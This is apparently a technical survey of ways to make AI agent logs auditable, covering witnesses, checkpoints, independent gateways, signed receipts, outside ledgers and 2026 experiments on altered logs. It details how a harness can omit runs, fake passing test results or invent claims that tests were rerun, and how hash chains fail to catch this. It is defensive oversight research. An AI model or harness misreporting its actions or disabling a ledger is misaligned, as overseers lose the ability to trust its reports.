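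Using several witnesses can protect against a dishonest one. If an auditor accepts a head only when *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it, two conflicting heads need 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. If two of three signatures are enough, one dishonest witness makes a fork possible. If the auditor requires four of five, the company needs three dishonest witnesses to create a fork, but two witnesses going offline at the same time would stop new checkpoints.

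### Where to put the checkpoints

A company can give its checkpoints to a private witness, such as its customer's accountant. It can send them to a timestamp authority, which signs a digest together with the current time. It can also publish them in a transparency log like those for web certificates, or on a public blockchain.

| Place | What the auditor trusts | What others can see | Prior agreement | Protection against forks |
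|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private witness | the witness | the witness sees counts and times | which witness | good if every auditor uses the same one |
| Timestamp authority | its clock and signing key | the authority sees a digest | which authority | none, since it signs any digest |
| Transparency log | the log's operator and those who check it | the public sees the published checkpoints | which log and which name in it | both versions are public if they are in the same log |
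| Public blockchain | that the chain keeps running and its past stays fixed | the public sees digests, times and the sender's address | which address | both versions are public if they come from the same address |

A timestamp authority protects privacy best but provides the weakest check. The company could have it stamp the heads of both versions at 14:20 and later show only the better one. The authority would see two unrelated digests and have no reason to notice. Timestamping still prevents the company from creating a third version next month and backdating it to today.

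Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain, which their own design uses. They argue that organizations in a dispute may never have agreed on a witness, a timestamp authority or a log, but anyone can read a public chain. They compared the methods by reasoning, without building or measuring the alternatives. They acknowledge that the verifier has to know which address belongs to the operator, for instance from a signed statement. If two entries from that address claim the same batch of records, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But an operator could use two addresses and give each auditor a different one, so the parties still have to agree on the address in advance.

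For an email agent, the buyer and the company normally have a contract that can name a witness. A blockchain would be more useful if the agent harmed someone who had no earlier dealings with the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and that write-once storage is enough for internal audits.

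### Why checkpoints cannot prove that a log is complete

Crosby and Wallach assume that clients follow the protocol when they submit events to the logger. In the email test the client is the company's own harness, and it may never submit run B at all. Here are two possible histories of the same afternoon:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | runs A and C | runs A and C, and run B on an engineer's laptop |
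| Company's log | eight records | the same eight records |
| Witness's checkpoint | 8 records, head 52fb | 8 records, head 52fb |
| "The agent wrote only to the finance team" | true | false |

An auditor who has only the log and the checkpoint sees the same evidence in both histories. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the second history and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can safely conclude only that the evidence does not settle the claim.

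*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this into a proof. Its model makes these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions but never records an action that did not happen.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot change or forge these records.
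- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- The auditor follows a sound rule, which returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. In all other cases it returns "undecidable".

A sound rule must return "undecidable" if the same records could come from a history in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. It follows that if the audited party could, in every possible history, add a violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, the auditor can never soundly return "supported". That answer is wrong if the claim is false, and if the claim is true, the same records could also come from a history with one extra, unrecorded violation that makes it false.

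Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints do not reveal a violation that the audited party never recorded, because it applies them only to the entries it chooses to submit. The unrecorded violation changes none of those entries, so the signatures verify, the links match and the witness holds the same head as if no violation had occurred. More witnesses, or more honest ones, would not change this.

The assumption that the company never invents records favors the company, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the company could also forge entries, even more histories would fit the same log. A more important limit is that the proof concerns certainty and doesn't estimate how likely an unrecorded run is. An auditor who would accept a probable answer could ask for the model provider's bill and look for more usage than runs A and C account for.

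Disproving a claim takes much less evidence. One authenticated email from the agent to J. Moss contradicts the claim that it wrote only to the finance team, even if many other records are missing. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the auditor also needs a complete record of approvals for the relevant period.

The proof also indicates that an auditor could accept the claim if any violation had to leave a trace in a record the company doesn't control. The remaining methods are all meant to create such traces.

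### Gateways that record every action

Suppose all of the agent's email has to go through a gateway that another party runs. If run B emails J. Moss, the gateway's delivery log contains that email even if the company's own log omits the run, so the two histories leave different records.

This works only if every action must pass through the gateway. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that some conditions are necessary for support, and gives such a gateway as an example of what else support would need. For the email agent, the company's servers must not be able to send mail by any other route. Even then, an engineer could bypass the gateway with a laptop and a free webmail account. An agent that can also run commands, change files and browse the web needs a gateway for each of these.

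A gateway may also record an email without showing who sent it, as with the unexplained fourth email in the paper's teaching case. The paper suggests that the gateway record which software sent each message.

The gateway in that case belongs to the same firm as the agent, and another department exports the gateway's log. This is independent enough for a manager checking on the team that runs the agent. A buyer who distrusts the whole firm needs a gateway run by someone else, such as an outside mail provider.

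It also matters who wrote the record of an approval. Record 4 in the email test is an approval for run B, but the harness wrote it. The paper proves that an auditor cannot support a claim that a person approved every action without independent records that show each approval together with the details that matter, such as the recipient and the attachment. It recommends a separate authorization server, which issues a permission naming both before the email goes out. One email in the teaching case has only a logged confirmation from the agent's chat window, which shows only that an event occurred in the interface under a user's account. Even a proper permission doesn't show whether the approver understood what the agent was about to send.

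### Comparing two records in both directions

An independent record is useful only if someone compares it with the company's log. The auditor checks each log against the other. An email that appears only in the gateway's log was omitted from the company's log, while one that appears only in the company's log was either invented or never sent. If the harness had recorded the finance team's address for run B's email, the email to J. Moss would appear only in the gateway's log, and an email to finance would appear only in the company's log.

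Matching is easiest if both records contain the same identifier for each email. Without one, the auditor has to match by recipient, time and attachment, and two similar emails sent in the same minute may be impossible to tell apart.

The comparison doesn't have to reveal every address. The harness could give the gateway the salt for the recipient field, and the gateway could compute the commitment itself from the address it actually uses. The auditor would compare commitments and ask the company to open only those that don't match.

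Dai and colleagues apply two-way comparison to whole agent runs. Whatever the harness writes in its log, it has to call the model and act on its environment, so their system keeps a separate ledger at these two points. The ledger stores every request to the model, every reply, every process started, and every file changed. Another small program copies the harness's log as it grows, so later edits show up directly. To compare the ledger with the harness's log, the software splits each into pieces, such as one model reply or one tool result, and looks for each piece in the other. This takes a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format and a list of exceptions for text the harness may properly write itself.

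The ledger must record both model traffic and processes. A harness could change a failed test into a pass before showing the result to the model. The false result would then appear in both the harness's log and the ledger's record of model traffic, so comparing the two would not reveal the change. The ledger's record of processes would reveal it, because it would contain the failed test's exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded.

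One remaining gap is that the prompts the harness writes have no outside witness. Another is that the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only its exit code, not its text. If the final step of run B had searched a mailbox and the harness had falsified the search results, the comparison might not detect the change.

Dai and colleagues also assume at first that the ledger's operator is honest, but an auditor of the email company can't assume that. They suggest checking the ledger against the model provider's copies of the calls, which the operator cannot change, and found that one provider's copies matched their ledger exactly. This check is convenient because the provider has already seen the prompts. It doesn't help if the company runs the model on its own computers, secretly uses a second provider, or is itself the provider, as when an AI laboratory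 tests an agent built on its own model.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that carries out an action can also sign for it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol called Sello for people whose agents run on someone else's computers. It protects the agent's owner against the operator:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorization token. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and the token issuer's signature, so neither the agent nor the operator can substitute another key.
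2. The service performs or refuses the action. It writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner later searches the log for a digest of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

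If the mail service in run B had used Sello, a receipt for the email would exist even if the harness had logged nothing. The operator could not forge one, because it lacks the service's signing key. If someone steals that key, the protocol rejects receipts based on when the log added them, since a thief could put any date in the receipt itself.

However, the email company is both the owner and the operator, so it could decrypt all the receipts and show the auditor only those from runs A and C. A buyer could prevent this by requiring test tokens that contain the buyer's encryption key instead. The receipts contain digests of inputs and outputs, so the buyer would still need the email itself, or a correct guess at its contents, to learn what the agent sent.

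Anyone can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token, and so can count how often an agent used a service with that token. Anyone who has the token can find all of its receipts.

Figuera acknowledges several gaps in Sello. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, and the owner can't tell this from an agent that did nothing. A service could also collude with the operator. The log might return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. To avoid this, the owner could download the whole log, search several logs or use one that provides a signed statement that its results are complete. Sello's first version requires none of these. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and none did when Figuera wrote the draft in May 2026.

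### Logging before execution

Logging a request before acting on it reveals actions that a crash interrupts. The protection is stronger if the action cannot proceed without the record. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) aims for a design in which every well-formed request leaves a signed record before it has any effect, and anyone who has kept a later head of the log can detect if that record is deleted.

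An independent mail gateway can enforce the order even if a dishonest harness skips its own logging step. The gateway could refuse to release an email until it receives a witness's signature on a checkpoint that covers the request. This would work like the browsers' rule for certificates and would remove the exposed interval for email requests. However, each email would have to wait for the witness's reply, and an outage at the witness would stop the agent from sending any email. A company might accept the delays and outages for outside emails but not for every file the agent reads.

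The auditor still needs a record of the result, because the email may bounce, and actions that don't go through the gateway remain invisible.

### Attested hardware

If no outside party is willing to run the gateway, the company could run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The environment can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains a digest of the running program. An auditor compares this digest with that of a published version of the gateway.

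Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work for their recorder and have not built it. They mention stolen attestation keys and channels outside the protected area as remaining risks. The auditor would no longer have to trust that the company left the recorder switched on, but would have to trust the hardware and the published program. Crosby and Wallach point out that trusted logging hardware in general has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, and in an audit of the email company, that attacker is the company itself. Somebody also has to read the published program, because a gateway that ignores certain addresses would still have a valid attestation.

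An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. The mail provider could reject any message from the agent's account that doesn't come from the attested gateway, but the company could still carry out run B on another computer with another account.

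## Experiments on altered and incomplete logs

In three studies from 2026, researchers altered agent logs and counted how often software or readers noticed. A recorder in one study caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, while a hash chain in another caught none of 28 false records. These results differ because the researchers interfered with the logs at different moments.

### Changes to a finished log

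Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on a log of 10,000 events from a simulated agent. The agent took eight types of action, such as reading a file, querying a database and asking for approval, and about 15% of the events happened at the same time as others. The researchers attacked the log by editing an event, deleting one, swapping two neighbouring events, or creating a fork. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end.

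To find out which part of the design detects which attack, they built the recorder up in five steps and attacked every version.

| Version | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Structured records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
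| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| With blockchain checkpoints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

The hash chain failed to detect one edit and one deletion, both of the log's last event. Each event stores only the previous event's hash, so no stored hash covers the last event. The chain detects reordering even at the end of the log, because swapping two neighbouring events always breaks at least one link.

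The 90% depends on which ten positions were chosen and is a poor measure of an attacker's chances. Someone who changed one of the 10,000 events at random would hit the unprotected one 0.01% of the time. But a company that wanted to turn run B's "fail" into a "pass" would change that event deliberately, because it is the run's last record and contains the score.

Merkle trees made changes to the final event detectable. The recorder builds a tree over every 100 events, so a changed final event no longer matches the hash stored when its tree was built. The log had 10,000 events, so the last one completed a batch. If it had stopped at event 10,030, the last 30 events would not yet have had a tree, and a change to the final one would presumably have gone undetected.

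To test forks, the researchers recorded a second history with a separate recorder and compared it with the original's checkpoints. All ten forks failed to match, but without checkpoints, both histories passed verification.

The simulated attacker was fairly weak because it did not recompute the later hashes after an edit. If it had, the chain alone would have caught none of the edits. The perfect scores with Merkle trees likewise depend on the attacker leaving the stored tree digests alone. Only the version with checkpoints would expose a company that rewrote its entire log, and only for events up to the latest checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting whether entries were cut from the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy kept elsewhere.

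No version raised a false alarm. The detection rates come from a single run with a fixed random seed, but more runs would probably change little, because each version's design determines which attacks it detects. The test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It includes no events that bypassed the recorder, and the researchers exclude such events from their goals.

The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find a relevant event. A text search of the plain log for a particular policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned just the correct one. They planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they warn against generalizing from this result.

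### Cutting off the end of a log

A log with its end missing still has valid links, so Zhou tested how much a checkpoint helps. The test log had 600 entries, and the auditor held checkpoints taken at 200 and 400 entries. Each checkpoint contained a count and a Merkle root and took up 191 or 192 bytes.

| Log shown to the auditor | Chain alone | Chain and the checkpoint at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries, unchanged | accepts | accepts |
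| The first 550 entries | accepts | accepts |
| The first 350 entries | accepts | rejects |
| All 600 entries, with entry 100 altered | rejects | rejects |

The cut to 550 removed only entries newer than the checkpoint. Up to 200 entries could have disappeared in this way.

The test measures exposure in entries, not how long a deletion would go unnoticed. Zhou's tool prepares checkpoints but does not send them, so the operator has to add software that sends them. If that software fails, the unprotected part of the log grows until someone repairs the software.

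In a broader set of 29 tests, every result matched Zhou's expectation, but the tool detected fewer than 29 attacks. Several tests were controls with nothing wrong, and in one the verifier accepted a log with its newest entries deleted, as Zhou expected.

Two other tests concern records that never get written. When Zhou made the log file read-only, the tool blocked the agent's action rather than let it run unrecorded. The other test used two real coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with a script instead of a model choosing the tool calls. None of the four forbidden actions left a file behind, and all four permitted ones went ahead. After a file edit, however, Codex never sent the event that reports a finished action, so the log for that edit contains the request and the decision but no result. The edit succeeded, but an auditor would see the same pattern if the agent had crashed.

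### What sixteen frameworks keep

Both of these recorders are research software. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen existing agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, to see whether each keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They left out Claude Code because its source is not public.

None of the sixteen frameworks does. Thirteen keep no audit log of this kind, and three (cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) write their own append-only log. deepseek-harness also adds a checksum, but it computes the checksum over its own record, so it could recompute the checksum after the record was changed.

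A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, made these judgments. It read a fixed version of each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases. For aider, it gave partial credit where Claude had given none. Of the sixteen verdicts, people checked only this one, and they agreed with Claude. Two people also checked Claude's judgments on other properties of the frameworks and agreed with 26 of 33, just under the 80% minimum the researchers had set, so the researchers draw no conclusions about those properties.

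Four of the sixteen projects had five or fewer code changes in the year before the survey, so the sample includes some barely maintained software. Excluding these four projects does not change the result.

### Records that were false before hashing

A framework could easily add a hash chain. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph, not written by the model, which said that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

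The chain verified in all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the false records. The researchers found all 28 by comparing the records with their outside ledger of model traffic. They found no discrepancies when they made the same comparison for the 28 untouched aider records from the main experiment.

The researchers repeated the test with stricter isolation. Aider could reach the model only through the ledger's proxy (a program that relays and records messages) and could not write entries in the ledger's name. All the counts stayed the same.

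The result of 28 out of 28 is not a general detection rate, because it covers only two kinds of falsehood in one program. Aider also completed each task in a single turn, so its records were short. The chain's score of 0 out of 28 is much easier to generalize, because the harness computes each hash from what it has written, whether or not that is true.

This is why the same kind of chain can detect nearly every change in one experiment and nothing in another.

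| When the fault enters the log | Experiment | Detected by the chain alone | Detected with outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hashing, by someone who edits or deletes an event | Bindschaedler and colleagues | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20, with Merkle trees and checkpoints |
| After hashing, by someone who cuts off the end | Zhou | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2, with a checkpoint |
| Before hashing, by the harness itself | Dai and colleagues | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28, with an outside ledger |

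A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 100% tamper detection for a log from which the harness had left out every inconvenient tool call.

### What readers noticed

An auditor without an outside ledger can still check the log for signs that it is altered or incomplete. Dai and colleagues tested how well language models and people do this.

The records came from five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each ran fourteen programming tasks twice, for up to seven minutes per run, giving 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated real production software failures, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs from open-source projects. These runs used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers later repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 84 runs on three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

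They copied 115 records from the main runs and changed one thing in each copy. They removed an item in 46 copies, rewrote one in 28 and added a false one in 41. A rewrite might turn a failed test into a passed one. The script that made the changes at first left clues, such as token counts that no longer added up. The researchers repaired it five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could pick the altered copy in only 57.5% of pairs when it saw both side by side, which was not significantly better than guessing. (DeepSeek V4 Pro managed 61%, which was.)

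Then each reader judged single records without seeing the other copy.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected 85% of the altered records, but it also called many untouched records altered. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from untouched ones, though it missed half the changes. The twenty human participants noticed 16 of the 46 removals, 7 of the 28 rewrites and 19 of the 41 additions. They were volunteers whom the researchers knew, so professional auditors might do better.

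Missing material was especially hard to notice, and neither of the two models tested could tell a record with an omission from an honest one. The researchers gave both models the false aider records along with honest ones and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph, because the paragraph claimed a test run for which the record showed no output. It rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

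The same three models were also able to identify the software fault the agent had been working on. They named it correctly in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs (in the order of the table) when given the record, but none exceeded 17% when given only the final code. Records are therefore useful for diagnosis even when readers cannot tell whether they are complete.

The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and classify whether they rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 87% of its quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check found it for only 69%. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the mechanical figures are too high, because they count tool results that the harness itself had recorded. An auditor who has a model summarize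 a log therefore can't rely on the model's own assessment of how well the summary is supported.

In the main runs, also giving the models the ledger changed how often they named the fault by at most two percentage points. The researchers used software, rather than the models, to find alterations using the ledger.

### Comparing records with the outside ledger

In its first test, this software found the changes in 98 of the same 115 altered records. The test was easy because the researchers could see these records when they wrote the software's rules, and the software could compare each copy with its original. Of the 17 misses, 15 were in SWE-agent's format, on which the researchers had run only the check for omissions.

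An auditor has no original to compare a record with, so the researchers altered 115 records from the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and had the software read them one at a time. It found 109 of the changes. The false alarms in this test are harder to interpret because they depend on the list of exceptions for the harness's own text. The software flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and one after they had read the records and extended the list.

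To rule out this kind of fitting, the researchers fixed all the rules and exceptions before the runs with GPT-5.5. The software then found 64 of 66 changes and reported no invented or rewritten text in the 84 untouched records. One of the two changes it missed was in a run's last tool result, which never goes back to the model. When the researchers compared untouched records with the ledger of a different run, the software flagged every one, so lax rules don't explain the lack of false alarms.

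The researchers later added cline and opencode under the same rules. The software found 52 of 56 changes and again raised no false alarm about invented text. That total includes a later correction to the opencode results. The planned script misread the exported database and found only three of opencode's eight omissions, but all eight appeared once the researchers decoded the export properly.

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exceptions and the relevant ledger entries, and asked it to add one falsehood to each of 100 records without being detected. The software caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It accepted all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run, because it checked only whether the sentence had occurred. For example, if the agent had once correctly reported that the tests passed, a harness could falsely repeat that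 report at a point where they had failed. A stricter version matched each sentence in the ledger to at most one sentence in the record. After a repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the attacker's second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

The hardest case is a harness that gives the model the same false result it writes in its log. In 14 runs, the researchers had mini-swe-agent report any failed test as passed. Three of these runs had no failing result to falsify. In each of the other 11, the exit code in the ledger contradicted the falsified record. None of the 14 honest comparison runs raised an alarm.

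### An omission that nobody planted

While checking unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, as released, leaves some of the model's tool calls out of its log. In the runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing, across 19 of 28 runs. Calls were most often missing because the model had made several in one reply. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so it rejected the reply, prompted the model to try again, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call had an argument it did not accept.

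SWE-agent's logs look orderly, and a hash chain over them would verify, but they omit the calls that SWE-agent rejected. An auditor may need to know about those calls even though SWE-agent never carried them out. For example, if a model's reply contained one call to email J. Moss and another to email the finance team, SWE-agent would reject the reply, and its log would show only the model's next request.

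The software flagged 15 of the 19 affected runs, using thresholds the researchers had fixed in advance. It had found 29 of 30 planted omissions in the same set of runs, so planted faults may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

Of the 365 untouched records that the researchers compared with the ledger, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, which suggests that the problem depends heavily on the harness.

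### Time, storage and cost

Hashing adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. They write that it adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures include the plain logging. At every hundredth event, the recorder also built a tree and signed a checkpoint, which took about 30 milliseconds. On 38 events from a real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

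The researchers project that checkpointing 100,000 events would cost $2.30, using 1,000 checkpoints of 100 events each. Blockchains such as Ethereum charge for computation in units called gas, and the researchers measured about 91,800 units per checkpoint on a test network. They assumed a gas price typical of a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and a price of $2,500 for one ether. On Ethereum itself, the same checkpoints would cost $6,885 at their assumed prices. Checkpointing every ten events would raise the total on the cheaper network to $22.95 and, at one event per second, reduce the exposed interval from 100 seconds to ten.

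Zhou's tool added a median of 85 milliseconds to each tool call, over a thousand times as long as the recorder took per event. The comparison is unfair because Zhou's figure includes loading a policy, deciding whether to allow the action, and waiting three times for the computer to confirm that data had reached the disk. Including startup time, the tool handled about four calls a second. The delay would be minor for most agents, which spend seconds waiting for a model, but it might matter for an agent that reads thousands of small files.

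The ledger in Dai and colleagues' experiment delayed each model call by about one millisecond. In the runs with GPT-5.5, it took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check. Most of that space was avoidable, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step and the ledger kept every version. The researchers calculate that the necessary content would take up 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

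### Whether the ledger itself was complete

An outside ledger is useful only if it records every event, and a busy system creates more opportunities for it to miss one. The three studies report a few relevant measurements but no proper load test.

The most direct check compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, all 708 calls matched exactly. For the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. All 426 matched, but the other 158 could not be checked this way.

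A ledger can also contain a call that the software cannot use. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the software matched 2,082 of 2,144 model calls (97%) with the harnesses' records. Most of the other 62 were SWE-agent's calls to submit its work, which contained no text. Twelve were commands shorter than 20 characters, the minimum length the software compares. An example is `cat TICKET.md`, which only displays a file. Harmful commands can be just as short, so an auditor should check short commands separately.

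A worse failure occurred when one run's record contained 4.5 million encoded null characters, which crashed both programs that write the ledger. The researchers fixed the fault and rebuilt that run's chain from files on disk. For an auditor, a chain rebuilt afterwards is weaker evidence than one written during the run. An agent that learned of such a fault might also be able to stop the ledger on purpose.

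Zhou ran the largest test of simultaneous activity, sending twenty tool calls at once, and lost none. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded up to 10,000 events in a run but measured only the time and space the events took. None of the three studies increased the number of agents or events until a recorder began to lose records, so a company with hundreds of agents would have to find that limit itself.

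### Missing runs and guessed contents

None of the three studies tested whether global sequence numbers reveal a missing run. Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked events within one log, and Zhou's tool keeps a separate chain for each agent and day. The database behind Dai and colleagues' ledger numbers its rows across all runs, but the row hashes cover neither this number nor the run's name, and the researchers did not try removing a run. The case for global numbering therefore rests only on reasoning about its design. An experiment could interleave many runs and delete or replace some of them. It could also include crashes and restored backups to measure how often a verifier wrongly reports a hidden run when a number has only been lost.

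None of them tried to guess the contents of a log from its hashes either. Two designs would have been natural targets. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores a plain hash of each payload, and Zhou's software commits to each action with an unsalted hash of the called tool's name, its input and a few other fields. Dai and colleagues' ledger contains the full text, so there is nothing to guess. The guessing times for the email agent are also only calculated from a measured hashing speed. To find out how much real logs reveal, a researcher could give a program the envelopes from an email agent and a company address book, then count how many recipients it recovers with and without salts.

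## What current tools, draft standards and law require

Five published designs for agent logs use some of these methods. Three of them number their records across runs, and one requires an outside party to hold the log. None specifies a salt for its content hashes.

Two of the designs come from research papers. *aiAuthZ* checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway, and Zhang's *Right to History* describes a logging program for personal computers. The third design, *halo-record*, is a free Python package on PyPI for companies that sell agents. The other two are draft formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general format for agent logs. Emirdag's draft applies SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture in which a separate service registers signed statements and issues receipts for them.

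| Design | What one chain or tree covers | What the numbering covers | Salted content hashes | Who holds checkpoints | Does anyone but the operator write records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halo-record | one log file | not stated | not stated | a witness, if the vendor uses one | no |
| *aiAuthZ* | all decisions at the gateway | the same decisions | no for messages, not stated for tool calls | left to the operator | not required |
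| Zhang's *Right to History* | all actions recorded on one computer | the same actions | no | nobody yet | no |
| Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* | one session | no numbers | no | a separate append-only store (recommended) | recommended at higher trust levels |
| Emirdag's SCITT draft | one agent's actions | the same actions | no | an independent custodian (required) | no, but the custodian checks each record |

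If the email company used Sharif's format, each run would be a session with its own chain, so handing over only the sessions for runs A and C would leave no trace of run B. With *aiAuthZ* or Zhang's program, omitting run B would leave a gap in the numbering, but the company could hide it by renumbering the remaining records, because neither design includes an outside party that holds checkpoints. Under Emirdag's draft, the custodian already has the numbered records, so renumbering them later would not work, and the company would have to keep run B from the custodian from the start.

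### halo-record and its witness

halo-record runs inside the agent's own program. It writes every tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line of a file, with a hash that covers the record and the previous hash. In a demonstration, users delete a line and reload a report, which then flags the deletion.

According to its description, the package is "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". The description says that a vendor can delete a bad day's records and recompute the chain, but it also says that a chain held by the vendor proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. The second claim is wrong, because a vendor can also hide an edit by recomputing the chain. Readers raised this objection to *Show HN*, the announcement that the package's author, Brian Kuan, posted on the forum Hacker News. Kuan replied that vendors would publish checkpoints on a schedule if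 customers demanded it, and that customers would notice a missed one.

The package supports this with an optional witness, which receives only the record count and the newest hash. Anyone can run a witness, but the example command stores the checkpoint in a local file, which a dishonest vendor could change along with the log. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness. He also said most adopters so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

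The halo-record package searches text for common formats of secrets and personal data and keeps a redacted summary, according to Help Net Security. Its description says it keeps such data out of the log "by construction", but the name of an unannounced product has no recognizable format and could end up in the summary. The log also contains hashes of the original values. The package has a command that prints the SHA-256 hash of any JSON value. If the recorder hashes arguments in the same way, an outsider could use this command to test guesses about them.

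### One row in aiAuthZ's log

*aiAuthZ*'s gateway adds one row to its log for every attempt to authenticate a user and every decision about a tool call. Suppose the agent in run B asks to email J. Moss and the gateway records its decision in row 7:

1. **Numbering.** The row gets the next number in the gateway's single series, whichever user or agent caused the row before.
2. **Hashing.** The gateway computes SHA-256 over the hash of row 6, the number 7 and the row's main fields, written as JSON in a fixed form. These fields include the decision and digests of the content. The content itself is in separate columns, which the gateway encrypts with its master key.
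3. **Verification.** A checking program recomputes the chain from the first row and reports the first break.
4. **Redaction.** When the retention period ends, the gateway empties the encrypted columns and marks row 7 as redacted. It also adds a new row to record the redaction. Row 7 still verifies.

Row 7 shows that the gateway allowed the email, but not necessarily that anyone sent it. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's own software carries out the call. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself.

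The digests stay in the log after redaction, and the digest of a user's message is a plain SHA-256 hash of the text. Users often answer an agent with "yes" or "go ahead", and anyone who can read the log could confirm such a message by hashing a guess and comparing it with the digest. The paper does not specify how the gateway computes digests of tool arguments. If the gateway also uses plain hashes for these, someone with a list of addresses could identify the recipient in row 7. The paper's claim that redacted content becomes "unrecoverable" is true only of content that nobody can guess.

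The gateway records a reason for each decision in readable form, so some content can be read without guessing. One of the paper's examples, `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, contains the path of the file the agent requested. If the reasons for refused emails follow the same pattern, they contain the recipient's address. If the hash covers the reason, the company could not remove the address later without breaking the chain. Older backups also keep the encrypted columns, which the master key can still decrypt.

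The gateway also issues a QR code as a receipt for each accepted message. The code is meant to remain readable after people forward or screenshot it, and in tests it verified 94% of the time on average across eight kinds of handling. But it contains the message's hash, so anyone who receives the image can test guesses about the message's content. The receipt is also weak evidence against the operator, which holds the secret key and could create a valid one itself. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests public-key signatures for disputes with the operator.

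### Registration under the SCITT draft

Emirdag requires one record for each "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

- transfers money or something else of value;
- creates, changes or ends a contract;
- uses regulated data;
- makes a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests;
- commits an outside system to something that is hard to undo.

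Sending an email meets the last condition. A test score normally meets none of the conditions, so run B might leave one record instead of four, and the "fail" might not be in the log.

The company must first register its signing key. Its software then signs each record and submits it to the custodian. Before admitting the record, the custodian checks that it has the required fields, the next number in the agent's series and the previous chain hash. The custodian then issues a signed receipt with the record's identifier, number, chain hash and time of admission.

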